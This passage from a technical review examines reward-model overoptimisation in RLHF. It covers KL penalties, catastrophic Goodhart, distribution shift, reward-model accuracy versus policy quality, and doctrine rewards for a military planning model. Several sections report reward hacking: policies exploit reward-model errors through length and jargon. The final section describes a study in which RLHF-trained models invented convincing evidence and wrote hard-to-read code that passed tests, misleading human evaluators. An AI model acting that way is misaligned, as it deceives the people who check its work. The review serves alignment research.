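If this finding holds generally, the penalty limits how far the policy moves but doesn't steer it towards better responses. A developer would still need to know how far the policy can move before its responses get worse, which is hard to measure with few experts to judge intermediate versions of the model.

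They also found that divergence is a poor way to compare methods, because PPO diverged far more than best-of-n for the same improvement and the same amount of overoptimisation. If gold reward peaks at 3 nats with best-of-n, it doesn't follow that PPO should stop at 3 nats. The two methods looked much more alike at equal proxy reward, though PPO reached a higher peak in gold reward.

### Later evidence

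Later experiments confirm the rise and fall but cast doubt on the exact formulas and on any universal safe distance. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), ordinary best-of-n still shows the pattern as the number of samples grows. The pattern also appears in methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold reward and found that the PPO formula fitted them with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. A quadratic curve in d, the shape used for best-of-n, fitted about as well as the PPO formula. The data therefore support a rise and fall more clearly than the logarithm in the PPO formula.

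The theory of Aouad and colleagues accounts for the early square-root rise. They advise letting the divergence budget grow in line with log(pM), where M is again the number of comparisons and p is the share of suitable responses. With 12,340 comparisons, lowering p from 100 percent to 1 percent cuts the budget from 9.4 to 4.8 nats, so the advice depends heavily on p, which nobody has measured for military plans. Their theory also gives an upper bound on the gain, which levels off rather than falls. This bound describes what a policy could gain by making good use of the labels, but a policy trained against a real reward model may start to get worse well before it uses up the budget.

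The safe distance also seems to vary between models. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) found that well-tuned training with a KL penalty remained stable, and divergence grew slowly after an initial rise. When the penalty was replaced with a bonus for varied output, a 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimised severely at divergences that models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters reached without immediate collapse. The earlier finding that two policies of different sizes peaked at almost the same divergence may therefore not hold in general.

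Accuracy can begin to fall early in training, even as the proxy reward rises. *Better Call Reward* (2026) tracks a legal reasoning model during GRPO training against a proxy reward. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50.0 to 33.3 percent. By the end of training, accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions was 43 percentage points lower than before training. The answers had also become 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon.

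The KL divergence logged at step 45 was 0.007, which may be an average per token, as GRPO software often logs it that way. If so, a 300-token answer would have diverged by about 2 nats. A total of 0.007 for the whole answer would seem far too small for such a change. Developers who set or compare divergence budgets need to check whether the figure is per token or per response.

### When a KL penalty gives no protection

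Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the KL penalty can fail to limit the damage from a reward model's errors when those errors are heavy-tailed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t, as 1/t³ does. Extreme values are rare in such a distribution, but much more common than in a normal one.

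A policy can behave like the baseline except that, with probability 1/t, it writes a response scoring above t. This raises the average score by about 1 or more, however large t is, because a gain of about t or more occurs one time in t. The table shows the divergence from the baseline that this requires for three distributions of baseline scores.

| Score exceeded (t) | Heavy tail, 1/t³ | Exponential tail, e^−t | Standard normal |
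|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 nats | 0.67 nats | 5.0 nats |
| 100 | 0.08 nats | 0.94 nats | 50 nats |
| 1,000 | 0.01 nats | 0.99 nats | 500 nats |

Extreme responses are so improbable under the normal distribution that making them even slightly common requires a large divergence from the original policy. With the heavy tail, the divergence needed to reach a given average score falls towards zero as the responses become more extreme. Kwa and colleagues prove that a policy can then reach any average score at any divergence above zero.

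At t = 1,000, the policy writes ordinary baseline responses 999 times in 1,000. If the remaining response scores high only because of an error in the reward model, gold reward hardly changes while proxy reward is very high. Increasing the penalty's weight doesn't rule out such policies, because the weight multiplies a divergence that is already close to zero. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

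The theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training would more likely increase both reward and divergence, which could still improve gold reward.

They also prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, gold reward keeps growing as the penalty weakens, provided that gold reward has no upper limit. The normal-error example is one such case.

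#### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, which has 7 billion. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were close to normally distributed. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the smaller model's scores also looked normally distributed, but it was unclear whether Starling's were.

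Random sampling is unlikely to find very rare responses, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for the token sequences that Starling would score highest. The best one they found scored only about 1.9 points above the chat model's average, and the chat model was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that produced it 1 percent of the time would raise its average score by about 0.02, with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model.

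This is good evidence that these two models don't have the heavy tails that the theorem requires, at least among the sequences searched, which were a tiny part of those possible. It is weaker evidence about other reward models. The tests also measured the distribution of scores, whereas the theorem concerns errors, and light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them.

Light tails would not make a reward model safe in any case, because its errors may depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which the errors average zero at every level of quality. Quality follows a standard normal distribution. The reward model scores very good and very bad responses perfectly, but its errors on responses within one standard deviation of average have a variance of 4. Very high scores then come mostly from mediocre responses with lucky errors. Among responses scoring above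 2, the average quality is about 0.57. Among those scoring above 4, it is about 0.32. (Kwa and colleagues say the average approaches zero as the threshold rises further. It actually approaches 1, but it never gets past that, however strict the selection.)

They suggest that this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall even though reward models appear to be light-tailed. Responses with large errors may have features that make them bad as well as overrated. They also mention that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones. Either way, they conclude that the KL penalty can't by itself explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

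### Responses unlike those the experts compared

In Gans's example, the baseline already wrote the overrated response occasionally. A trained policy can also move to responses that the baseline would almost never write. The reward model must then score responses outside the range it learned from, which is called distribution shift.

Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. Suppose that plans improve up to 30 pages and get worse beyond that, so that

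quality = 1 − ((pages − 30)/20)²

If the baseline writes plans of 10 to 25 pages, the longer of two plans is always better, so a reward model that judges only by length would have 100 percent accuracy on held-out pairs. If training then pushed the policy to 60 pages, quality would fall to −1.25, lower than that of any plan the experts saw. A larger test set of baseline plans would not reveal the problem. Gao and colleagues report that in some of their other experiments, optimised policies wrote very long answers when short ones would have been better.

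More training data of the same kind may not help either. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, analyse a reward model that can't represent human preferences exactly, as is normal. Such a model can't be accurate everywhere, and ordinary training prioritises accuracy on the responses that the baseline writes most often. Even with unlimited comparisons of baseline responses, the reward model would converge on the best fit for the baseline, which is generally not the best fit for the policy once it has changed. Training may then fail to reach the best policy however long it continues.

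In the length example, a reward model whose score can only rise or fall steadily with length will score longer plans higher if it is trained on plans of 10 to 25 pages, and shorter plans higher if it is trained on plans of 40 to 60. A more flexible model could learn that quality peaks at 30 pages, but only if its training data included plans on both sides of the peak. A few thousand expert comparisons will leave many such gaps in the training data. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes strong optimisation as pushing policies into those regions, where training examples are sparse and superficial signs of quality dominate the score.

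*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) names distribution shift as the main reason why a reward model with low test error can still produce a policy far worse than the best one available. It also proves that a sufficiently low test error guarantees a good policy. Gans's example shows how both can be true. For a given set of baseline probabilities, a low enough error would rule out misranking C. But for any error level above zero that a developer accepts, C could be rare enough that misranking it would keep the error within that level. If the baseline wrote C once in a million responses, the reward would rank more than 99.999 percent of distinct pairs correctly, and the strongest optimisation would still end at a quality of 0.4. Producing C every time would take 13.8 nats instead of 3.9.

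How far a policy moves from the baseline is therefore informative, but it doesn't determine the harm. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a policy can move far in a direction where the scores remain accurate, or a short way towards an error close to the baseline. In one production system Wahi describes, a revised prompt raised the pass rate on one of an automatic judge's criteria from 23.1 to 80.0 percent by adopting vocabulary that the judge rewarded. The system's task was to find defects, and its precision at doing so did not change.

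Held-out accuracy on baseline responses can stay at 78 percent throughout training because the test pairs and the reward model do not change. On-policy accuracy, which Razin and colleagues measured separately, is calculated on pairs of responses that the policy generates, so it can change as the policy changes.

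## Does a more accurate reward model produce a better model?

A more accurate reward model usually produces a better policy. Accuracy predicts best-of-n results fairly well. In reinforcement learning, it distinguishes bad reward models from adequate ones, but adequate reward models with quite different accuracies often produce policies of about the same quality.

### Measuring what an imperfect reward model costs

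*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) uses the term policy regret for the quality a policy loses because its reward model is imperfect. Regret is the gap in gold reward between the trained policy and the best policy possible within the same limit on KL divergence, divided by the gap between the best and worst policies possible within that limit. If the best policy would reach a gold reward of 3, the worst −1, and the trained policy 2, the regret is 1/4.

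Nobody can find the best possible policy for a real language model, so Wen and colleagues used a policy trained on the gold reward instead. They trained a second policy on the proxy with identical settings and divided its gain in gold reward by the first policy's gain. If the first policy gains 2.0 and the second gains 1.5, training on the proxy produces 75 percent of the gain from training on the gold reward.

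They built ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model by randomly flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Every reward model took a turn as the gold reward, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. The rank correlation between a proxy's accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO without a KL penalty. (A rank correlation is 1 when two orderings match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated.)

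Kendall's tau was 0.66 for best-of-n and 0.47 for PPO, so a developer who always chose the more accurate of two proxies would get the better policy about 83 percent of the time with best-of-n and 73 percent with PPO. Proxies with similar accuracy still led to quite different results. Gold reward hardly fell as best-of-n grew stronger when the gold reward model was trained on unflipped labels, but it fell noticeably for nearly every proxy when 15 percent of the gold model's training labels were flipped.

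These correlations are probably higher than a developer should expect in practice. The ten reward models had the same base model and training pairs, and differed only in label noise. The reward models a developer chooses between also differ in their base models, their training data and the shortcuts they have learned, and accuracy may not capture those differences.

#### More responses per prompt

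Wen and colleagues also looked for a better way to measure accuracy. Testing on five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. When the total number of responses was fixed, using more responses per prompt generally worked better than using more prompts.

But ranking five responses takes several comparisons, while ranking two takes one. With the number of comparisons fixed and annotator mistakes simulated, the extra responses still helped predict best-of-n results, though the benefit faded quickly when there were few comparisons. They had no significant advantage for PPO. A team with a few hundred expert comparisons for testing would gain little from ranking five responses instead of two.

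The subject of the test mattered more. For best-of-n on mathematics prompts, accuracy on mathematics pairs correlated at 0.61 with the outcome, while accuracy on chat, code or safety pairs correlated at only 0.24 to 0.34. A high score on a general benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a reward model will pick good military plans. With PPO, matching the subject did not reliably help predict the outcome, perhaps because training on one kind of prompt also changes the policy's answers to others.

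### A plateau in PPO results

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether more accurate reward models produce better models on tasks that mostly have correct answers, such as mathematics, coding and factual questions. In its benchmark, a reward model must pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25 percent.

For best-of-n sampling, researchers scored 113 reward models on the benchmark and used each to select one of 16 responses to every task prompt. The correlation between benchmark scores and best-of-n performance was 0.87.

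They then ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting from a supervised 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Nine of the reward models came from the Tulu family and were trained on prompts like those used in PPO. Their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5, but the policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. Within this group, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result, calculated from the published table, is −0.26. For best-of-n, the correlation across the same nine reward models is 0.71, but it drops to 0.35 without the weakest one.

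| Reward models | Benchmark score | Policy after PPO (54.1 before) |
|---|---|---|
| Nine from the Tulu family, with matching prompts | 49.8 to 68.5 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Three deliberately poor ones from the same family | 41.4, 22.1 and 6.1 | 56.4, 54.2 and 38.0 |
| Two from the same family, with different training prompts | 65.8 and 67.1 | 58.5 and 57.0 |
| Three built on Llama Instruct | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

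The three reward models built on Llama Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and were the best three of the 17 for best-of-n, so they could recognise good responses. But two of them produced less than two points of improvement. Malik and colleagues conclude that a developer should use a top reward model's training recipe on a base model from the policy's own family, rather than download the reward model itself.

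On the original RewardBench, which uses pairs, the nine reward models on the plateau score between 76.2 and 85.9 percent. Four of them score between 78.4 and 78.8 percent, and the policies trained with those four score from 59.5 to 60.3, which is most of the spread among all nine policies. This shows that a few points of accuracy can make little difference to the policy, although 78.4 percent accuracy on expert comparisons is a different measurement.

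There are three reasons to be cautious about the plateau. Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint found over several training settings, which hides any later decline. DPO on the same preference data reached 60.3, so the limit may lie in the policy or the data rather than in the reward models. Finally, the evidence that low scores do harm comes from reward models that the team deliberately trained on flipped preferences. None scored between 41.4 and 49.8, so the results don't show where the plateau begins.

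### Why the correlations differ so much

Studies from 2026 report correlations between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the model trained with it that range from about 0.7 to below zero. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models with 13 reward models each, chosen to cover a wide range of benchmark scores. The rank correlation between accuracy and the gain in gold reward was below 0.4 for all four language models and sometimes negative.

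*R-Align* (2026) studies generative reward models, which write out a judgment instead of producing a score. Their accuracy on HelpSteer3 correlated at 0.37 with the quality of the trained policies. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for individual users' preferences, reports correlations of 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for PPO. In counselling, *PRMB* reports a correlation of 0.70 for best-of-n, but it measures success by how closely the chosen replies resemble those of human counsellors, and a good reply can be worded differently.

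| Study | What varied between reward models | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Label noise only | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Malik and colleagues | Base model, data and training settings | 0.87 | No trend among the nine on the plateau |
| *PRMB* | Mixed existing models | 0.70 | |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | Mixed existing models | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Shang and colleagues | Mixed existing models | | Below 0.4 |
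| *R-Align* | Mixed generative models | | 0.37 |

Part of the difference is statistical. The generative reward models in *R-Align* had accuracies between 73 and 76 percent, and such a narrow range makes a correlation hard to detect. The coefficients in *Personalized RewardBench* are all multiples of 1/35, which is consistent with a sample of six reward models. With a sample that small, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The 113 reward models behind the 0.87 figure ranged from poor to excellent, which makes a high correlation easier to get.

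Developers usually choose among several reward models whose accuracies are within a few points of each other, and rarely between a terrible one and an excellent one. The low correlations therefore apply better to their situation.

### Why a perfect ranking can teach slowly

Reinforcement learning changes a response's probability in proportion to how far its score is from the policy's average. It therefore depends on the size of the gaps between scores, which accuracy does not measure.

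Suppose a policy writes two plans equally often, and two reward models both rank them correctly. The first model scores the plans 0.9 and 0.1, so each score lies 0.4 from the average, and training strongly favours the better plan. The second scores them 0.51 and 0.49, so each score lies 0.01 from the average, and training barely changes the policy.

Reward variance is the average squared distance from the mean score, over the responses that the policy is likely to write. It is 0.16 in the first case and 0.0001 in the second. Razin and colleagues prove that the training time needed for a given improvement is at least

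constant × (reward variance)^(−1/3)

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,600, as in this example, makes that minimum about 12 times as long. The bound applies to the gold reward as well as the proxy. It holds because low variance makes the objective's slope small at the starting policy. Razin and colleagues show that the slope can't steepen quickly, so the policy stays near its starting point for a long time.

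They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks nearly every pair wrongly. The inaccurate model only has to score one excellent response far above all the others. With 1,000 possible responses, it could rank every pair of the other 999 wrongly, for an accuracy of 0.2 percent, and training would still move quickly to the excellent response. This extreme case is designed to show that a reward model's accuracy doesn't guarantee anything about training speed.

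Reward variance is only comparable between reward models after putting their scores on a common scale, because multiplying every score by ten would raise the variance a hundredfold. Even then, a reward model can have low variance if it scores competent plans far above incoherent ones but gives nearly equal scores to the competent plans that the baseline actually writes. GRPO divides scores by their spread within each prompt's group, which should compensate for scores that are merely close together, but it would also magnify any noise in the small differences.

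### On-policy and off-policy accuracy

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on a policy with 2.8 billion parameters. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of on-policy and off-policy pairs. The on-policy pairs were responses from the policy before reinforcement learning, and the off-policy pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public data set of other models' responses. A strong reward model served as the gold reward and labelled all the pairs. The researchers made a sixth reward model by shrinking the gaps between the gold model's scores without changing their order.

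| Share of on-policy training pairs | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy | Rank by gold gain after one epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% | 3 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% | 2 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% | 1 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% | 4 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% | 6 |
| Compressed gold scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% | 5 |

(The last column follows from the published rank correlations, which fit only one order of the six.)

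Of the five reward models, the one trained only on other models' responses had the highest off-policy accuracy, at 76.2 percent. But its accuracy on the policy's own responses was only 58.7 percent, and it produced the smallest gain. A developer who tested the reward models only on pairs of other models' responses would have chosen the worst one for training the policy. The reward model trained on an even mixture of both kinds of response produced the best results.

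After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in gold reward, while accuracy measured on both kinds of pairs had a correlation of −0.40. The average of variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94. A reward model's scores need to vary enough to change the policy and be accurate enough for that change to be an improvement.

The negative correlation for accuracy comes from the artificial sixth reward model, which was designed to have perfect accuracy but train the policy slowly. Among the five ordinary reward models, the ranks in the table give a correlation of 0.6 for variance, 0.6 for on-policy accuracy and 0.7 for the average of the two accuracies. Five reward models are too few to compare these correlations, and variance and on-policy accuracy rise together across all five. The experiment confirms that low variance can limit a policy's improvement, but it doesn't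 show that variance is the better predictor for reward models trained in the usual way.

High variance also doesn't guarantee a better model. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4 percent, had the highest variance for every policy. It raised the proxy reward the most, but didn't produce the best gold reward because it was inaccurate. The best reward model varied by policy.

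Wen and colleagues got a different result when they tested on-policy, measuring accuracy on responses from the model they were optimising. The correlation between accuracy and the outcome fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-n and rose only from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO. This is probably because their reward models differed only in random label noise, which lowers accuracy on all kinds of responses. Razin and colleagues' reward models had learned from different kinds of responses, so each was more accurate on some kinds than on others. Reward models trained on expert comparisons may resemble Razin and colleagues' models, especially if the experts compared plans written by people or by an older model.

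### Errors that do no harm

Some wrong rankings have no effect on training, and a few can speed it up. Shang and colleagues analyse a simple policy that has a separate adjustable weight for each response. Training changes that weight at a rate of

probability of the response × (its score − the average score)

Suppose a policy writes an excellent plan 0.1 percent of the time, a mediocre one 10 percent of the time and a bad one the rest of the time, and a correct reward model scores them 1, 0.8 and −1. The average score is about −0.82. The mediocre plan's weight then grows 89 times as fast as the excellent plan's, because the policy writes it much more often. Soon the policy writes the mediocre plan almost every time. By then the average score is close to 0.8, so the excellent plan scores only 0.2 above average. Progress almost stops because that advantage is small and the excellent plan has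 become even rarer.

If the reward model wrongly scored the mediocre plan at −1, only the excellent plan would be above average, and the policy would move straight towards it. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the excellent plan is rare enough at the start. Their proof assumes that training has access to every possible response. In practice, the policy has to generate an excellent plan before training can reinforce it, so a developer should check that better plans appear in the samples before deliberately marking down mediocre ones.

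Other errors hardly matter because the policy almost never writes the responses involved, or because an overrated response still scores below the policy's average. Shang and colleagues use the second case to define harm-aware accuracy, which doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if every rejected response scores below that average. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that gain also stayed below 0.4.

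### When the more accurate checkpoint trains a worse policy

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), a judge with 4 billion parameters learned to compare short stories. Its accuracy rose from 79.2 percent after 250 training steps to 82.3 percent after 300, but the policy trained with the earlier version was better.

They also compared judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that answer immediately. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with the less accurate judge reached the higher peak rating. The average lead was 126 Elo points, which on the usual scale corresponds to winning 67 percent of comparisons.

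This second result is less certain. The gold reward was a model that also answers immediately, so it may favor the same kinds of stories as the immediate judges. When Raychev and colleagues had a different language model compare 80 pairs of stories, it chose the story from the policy trained by an immediate judge in 42, close to an even split. In one setting, the higher-rated policy was also repetitive, with 94 percent of its stories opening with the same line.

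The length of training also changed the ranking. A policy trained with the reasoning judge peaked at a rating of 803 and then fell to 501. By the same step, the policy trained with an untrained version of that judge, which was about 60 percent accurate, had reached 542. The trained judge was more than 20 points more accurate, and its policy was much better at its peak but slightly worse at the end. The judge's accuracy on a fixed set of human-written stories did not predict this overoptimisation.

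### What human judges preferred

Most of these experiments use a model or an automatic test to judge the final policy, but Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) used human judges in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They compared reward models trained on human labels with reward models trained on a language model's labels, and measured the accuracy of both against human choices.

On summarisation, the reward model trained on human feedback was 78.7 percent accurate and the one trained on AI feedback was 74.2 percent accurate when both started from the supervised baseline. The policy trained on human feedback used a slightly more accurate reward model, which started from the pretrained model and reached 79.3 percent. Compared with the baseline's summaries, people preferred that policy's 73 percent of the time and the AI-feedback policy's 71 percent of the time. When people compared the two policies' summaries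 directly, they preferred each equally often.

| Source of the labels | Reward model accuracy | Policy's win rate over the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| People | 79.3% | 73% |
| Large model, detailed prompt with reasoning | 74.2% | 71% (67% in a second evaluation) |
| Large model, short prompt | 77.9% | 63% (second evaluation) |
| Small model, detailed prompt with reasoning | 66.4% | 68% |

The test may have favoured the reward model trained on human labels, because its training and test labels came from the same source. It could gain accuracy by learning those annotators' habits, which would not necessarily improve the summaries. This bias can't explain the results in the two middle rows, where both reward models learned from the same large model. The one with 77.9 percent accuracy produced the worse policy, which lost the direct comparison 41 to 59, a statistically significant difference.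 After a correction for length, the split was 45 to 55.

Labels from the detailed prompt agreed with people 78.0 percent of the time, against 76.1 percent for labels from the short prompt. The better labels led to the better policy, even though the reward model trained on them scored 3.7 points lower. Lee and colleagues warn that this compares only two policies.

On two dialogue tasks, the reward model trained on human labels was again more accurate. For helpfulness, reward models with accuracies of 76.0 and 67.8 percent produced policies that beat the baseline about equally often, 64 and 63 percent of the time. For harmlessness, the policy trained with the less accurate reward model (69.7 percent, compared with 72.1 percent) was safer, with 88 percent of its responses rated harmless, compared with 76 percent for the other policy.

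Lee and colleagues picked each final policy from four high-scoring checkpoints, using a language model's verdicts and their own reading. This selection would have excluded policies that had begun to deteriorate and may have narrowed the differences between reward models.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* also draws on human judgment. It collected public votes on policies trained with different reward models and checked which of 12 metrics best predicted the votes. But for the nine reward models on the PPO plateau, the correlation between accuracy on the benchmark's human preferences and PPO results is only 0.12, calculated from the table that Malik and colleagues published. The two large 2026 experiments, by Shang and colleagues and Raychev and colleagues, used models as judges. None of these studies asked domain experts to judge policies trained with rival reward models.

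### When accuracy matters, and what to measure beside it

Accuracy matters most in best-of-n sampling, which uses only the order of the scores. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this method, however large or small the gaps between its scores. Accuracy also matters when a reward model is poor enough to push the policy in the wrong direction. In a short reinforcement learning run with an adequate reward model, the spread of scores and how well the reward model suits the policy can matter more than several percentage points of accuracy.

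Accuracy becomes important again in a long training run, because the policy has time to move toward responses that the reward model scores wrongly. Razin and colleagues found that policies trained with more accurate reward models typically reached a given gold reward with less divergence from the starting policy. But by then the relevant accuracy is on the policy's new responses, not on the original preference pairs.

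Reward variance is the easiest measure to add because it needs no expert labels. A developer can sample several responses to each training prompt from the supervised baseline, score them with each candidate reward model, and compare the spread of scores on a common scale. To measure on-policy accuracy, experts must label pairs of the baseline's own responses. With 300 pairs, the margin of error would be about 5.5 points at an accuracy near 60 percent, which is small enough to detect a fall from 76 to 59 percent but too large to choose between reward models at 59 and 62 percent.

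The choice of pairs should also suit the training method. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy predicted PPO results best when the test pairs matched a top response with a middling one, while pairs of middling and poor responses worked better for best-of-n. PPO moves the policy further towards high-scoring responses than best-of-n does, so errors among good responses do more harm. Experts who compare plans for PPO should therefore see some pairs in which the better plan is very good, although these take longer to judge.

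Generative reward models can also be evaluated on their written reasoning. *R-Align* scores them on whether the verdict is correct and the reasoning is sound. This score had a correlation of 0.95 with the quality of the trained policies, compared with 0.37 for accuracy alone. The comparison included reward models trained with the paper's own method, so the correlation may be lower for others.

Testing the policy directly is more informative than any of these. If experts truly preferred one policy's responses 59 percent of the time, as in the summarisation experiment, about 240 independent comparisons would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. That is about 2 percent of the 12,340 comparisons that Imanov and colleagues used to train and test their reward model.

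## What goes wrong when the reward stands for adherence to doctrine?

Even a reward model that ranks responses exactly as experts do can reward the wrong thing if the experts' choices reflect something other than how good the plan is. Imanov and colleagues asked their experts to weigh quality and doctrinal adherence in the same choice, so the reward model was trained on choices that don't record which of the two decided them.

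Doctrine is a military's official account of how its forces should operate. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff, in *Joint Doctrine Publications*, describe it as fundamental principles that guide forces towards a common objective and represent what works best. Since January 2019 they have also called it "official advice" and said that "the judgment of the commander is paramount in all situations". A US commander may therefore depart from doctrine for good reason, but not from the law of armed conflict, which doctrine incorporates.

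### Citing doctrine, complying with it and planning well

A reward for adherence might track how often a plan cites doctrine, whether its content complies, or whether the plan is likely to work. A plan that does well on one of these often does well on the others, but not always. If doctrine calls for a reserve force, a plan that keeps one on the wrong side of a river is bad even though it complies. Committing every unit at once breaks the same rule, but may be the right choice for a two-hour raid.

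A model can also cite a document without using its contents. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models analyse a military situation before planning begins. One scenario included a table of seven governments that had offered help. A brief by the model Claude Opus 5 cited the table three times but named none of the governments, referring only to "willing regional partners". A reader who checked only the citations would have passed the brief, but the staff could not have learned from it which embassies to call.

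### What the military doctrine scores measure

Imanov and colleagues compared their planning model, GIPFEL-I, with human planners and three older language models.

| | Plan quality (out of 10) | Doctrine precision | Doctrine recall | Severe violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIPFEL-I | 8.42 | 91.2% | 87.6% | 1.2% |
| Human planners | 7.89 | 68.3% | 82.1% | 4.7% |
| Claude-2 | 6.91 | 76.8% | 71.3% | 5.9% |
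| GPT-4 | 6.73 | 73.4% | 69.2% | 7.8% |
| Defense Llama | 5.84 | 68.9% | 64.7% | 11.3% |

Human planners come second for quality but last for precision, behind GPT-4, whose plans the panel rated more than a point lower. Precision is the only measure that suggests experts plan better by following doctrine less, since recall and severe violations both rank the five in the same order as quality.

Precision normally describes a search, so it may not describe the plans at all. If a reviewer flags 100 passages as contradicting doctrine and 91 of them really do, precision is 91 percent. Imanov and colleagues use the term this way when they write that GIPFEL-I identifies contradictions with 91 percent precision, and when they compare its 12 minutes with 240 minutes for human review. Elsewhere they give 91 percent as the model's doctrinal consistency after RLHF.

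One score can't measure both how well a reviewer finds contradictions of doctrine and how consistently a plan follows it, because a careful reviewer may still write plans that break doctrine. If the table measures reviewing, human reviewers raised more false alarms than GPT-4 but also found more of the contradictions, and the table doesn't show how closely anyone's plans followed doctrine. If it measures consistency, a score of 91 percent means that a plan with 200 doctrinal statements would still contradict doctrine about 18 times.

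#### What removing reinforcement learning shows

Imanov and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time.

| Part removed | Fall in quality | Fall in doctrine score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention across documents | 0.81 | 6.5 |
| Module combining land, air, sea, space and cyber | 0.68 | 3.1 |
| Encoding of dates | 0.53 | 1.4 |
| RLHF | 0.44 | 7.0 |
| Doctrine layer | 0.40 | 12.9 |

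If these figures are right, RLHF improved both adherence to doctrine and quality. The quality gain of 0.44 is about half the standard deviation of the panel's ratings for the full model. But the planners chose on both criteria at once, so training could have improved each separately, and the gains can't show that adherence made the plans better. Across the five rows, the largest fall in doctrine score came with the smallest fall in quality. The correlation between the two columns is −0.44, but five rows are too few to establish a trade-off.

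RLHF was also not what put the model ahead of human planners. Without it, the model's plans still scored 7.98, against 7.89 for theirs.

The doctrine layer complicates the picture further, because it pulls the model towards doctrine before any expert compares two plans. During pretraining, the developers added a penalty of the form

doctrine loss = 0.15 × distance between the output's embedding and doctrine's embedding

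An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar content have similar lists. The final doctrine score reflects this penalty as well as the experts' preferences. Imanov and colleagues also use similarity to doctrine embeddings as an evaluation measure. If that measure contributed to the doctrine score, the score partly measures what the model was trained on.

Similar embeddings are also weak evidence of compliance. An order to hold fire near a hospital and an order to open fire near it share most of their words, so their embeddings may be close even though the first is lawful and the second probably is not.

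### Doctrinal wording without substance

A policy could raise its reward just by sounding more doctrinal. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models favour jargon far more than people do. Even experts who know what the terms mean may miss the problem, because training can also produce text that misleads the people who check it.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with two small language models trained by PPO. One answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs. People had three minutes to judge whether an answer was correct, or ten minutes for a program. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could measure how often people approved wrong ones.

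| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval (points) | Wrong outputs approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on judgments of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and still passed the evaluators' own tests. Models rewarded for correct answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed rewards caused the misleading behavior.

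#### A challenge to the result

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training code had cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 percent of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model never saw the passages. The policy therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound correct.

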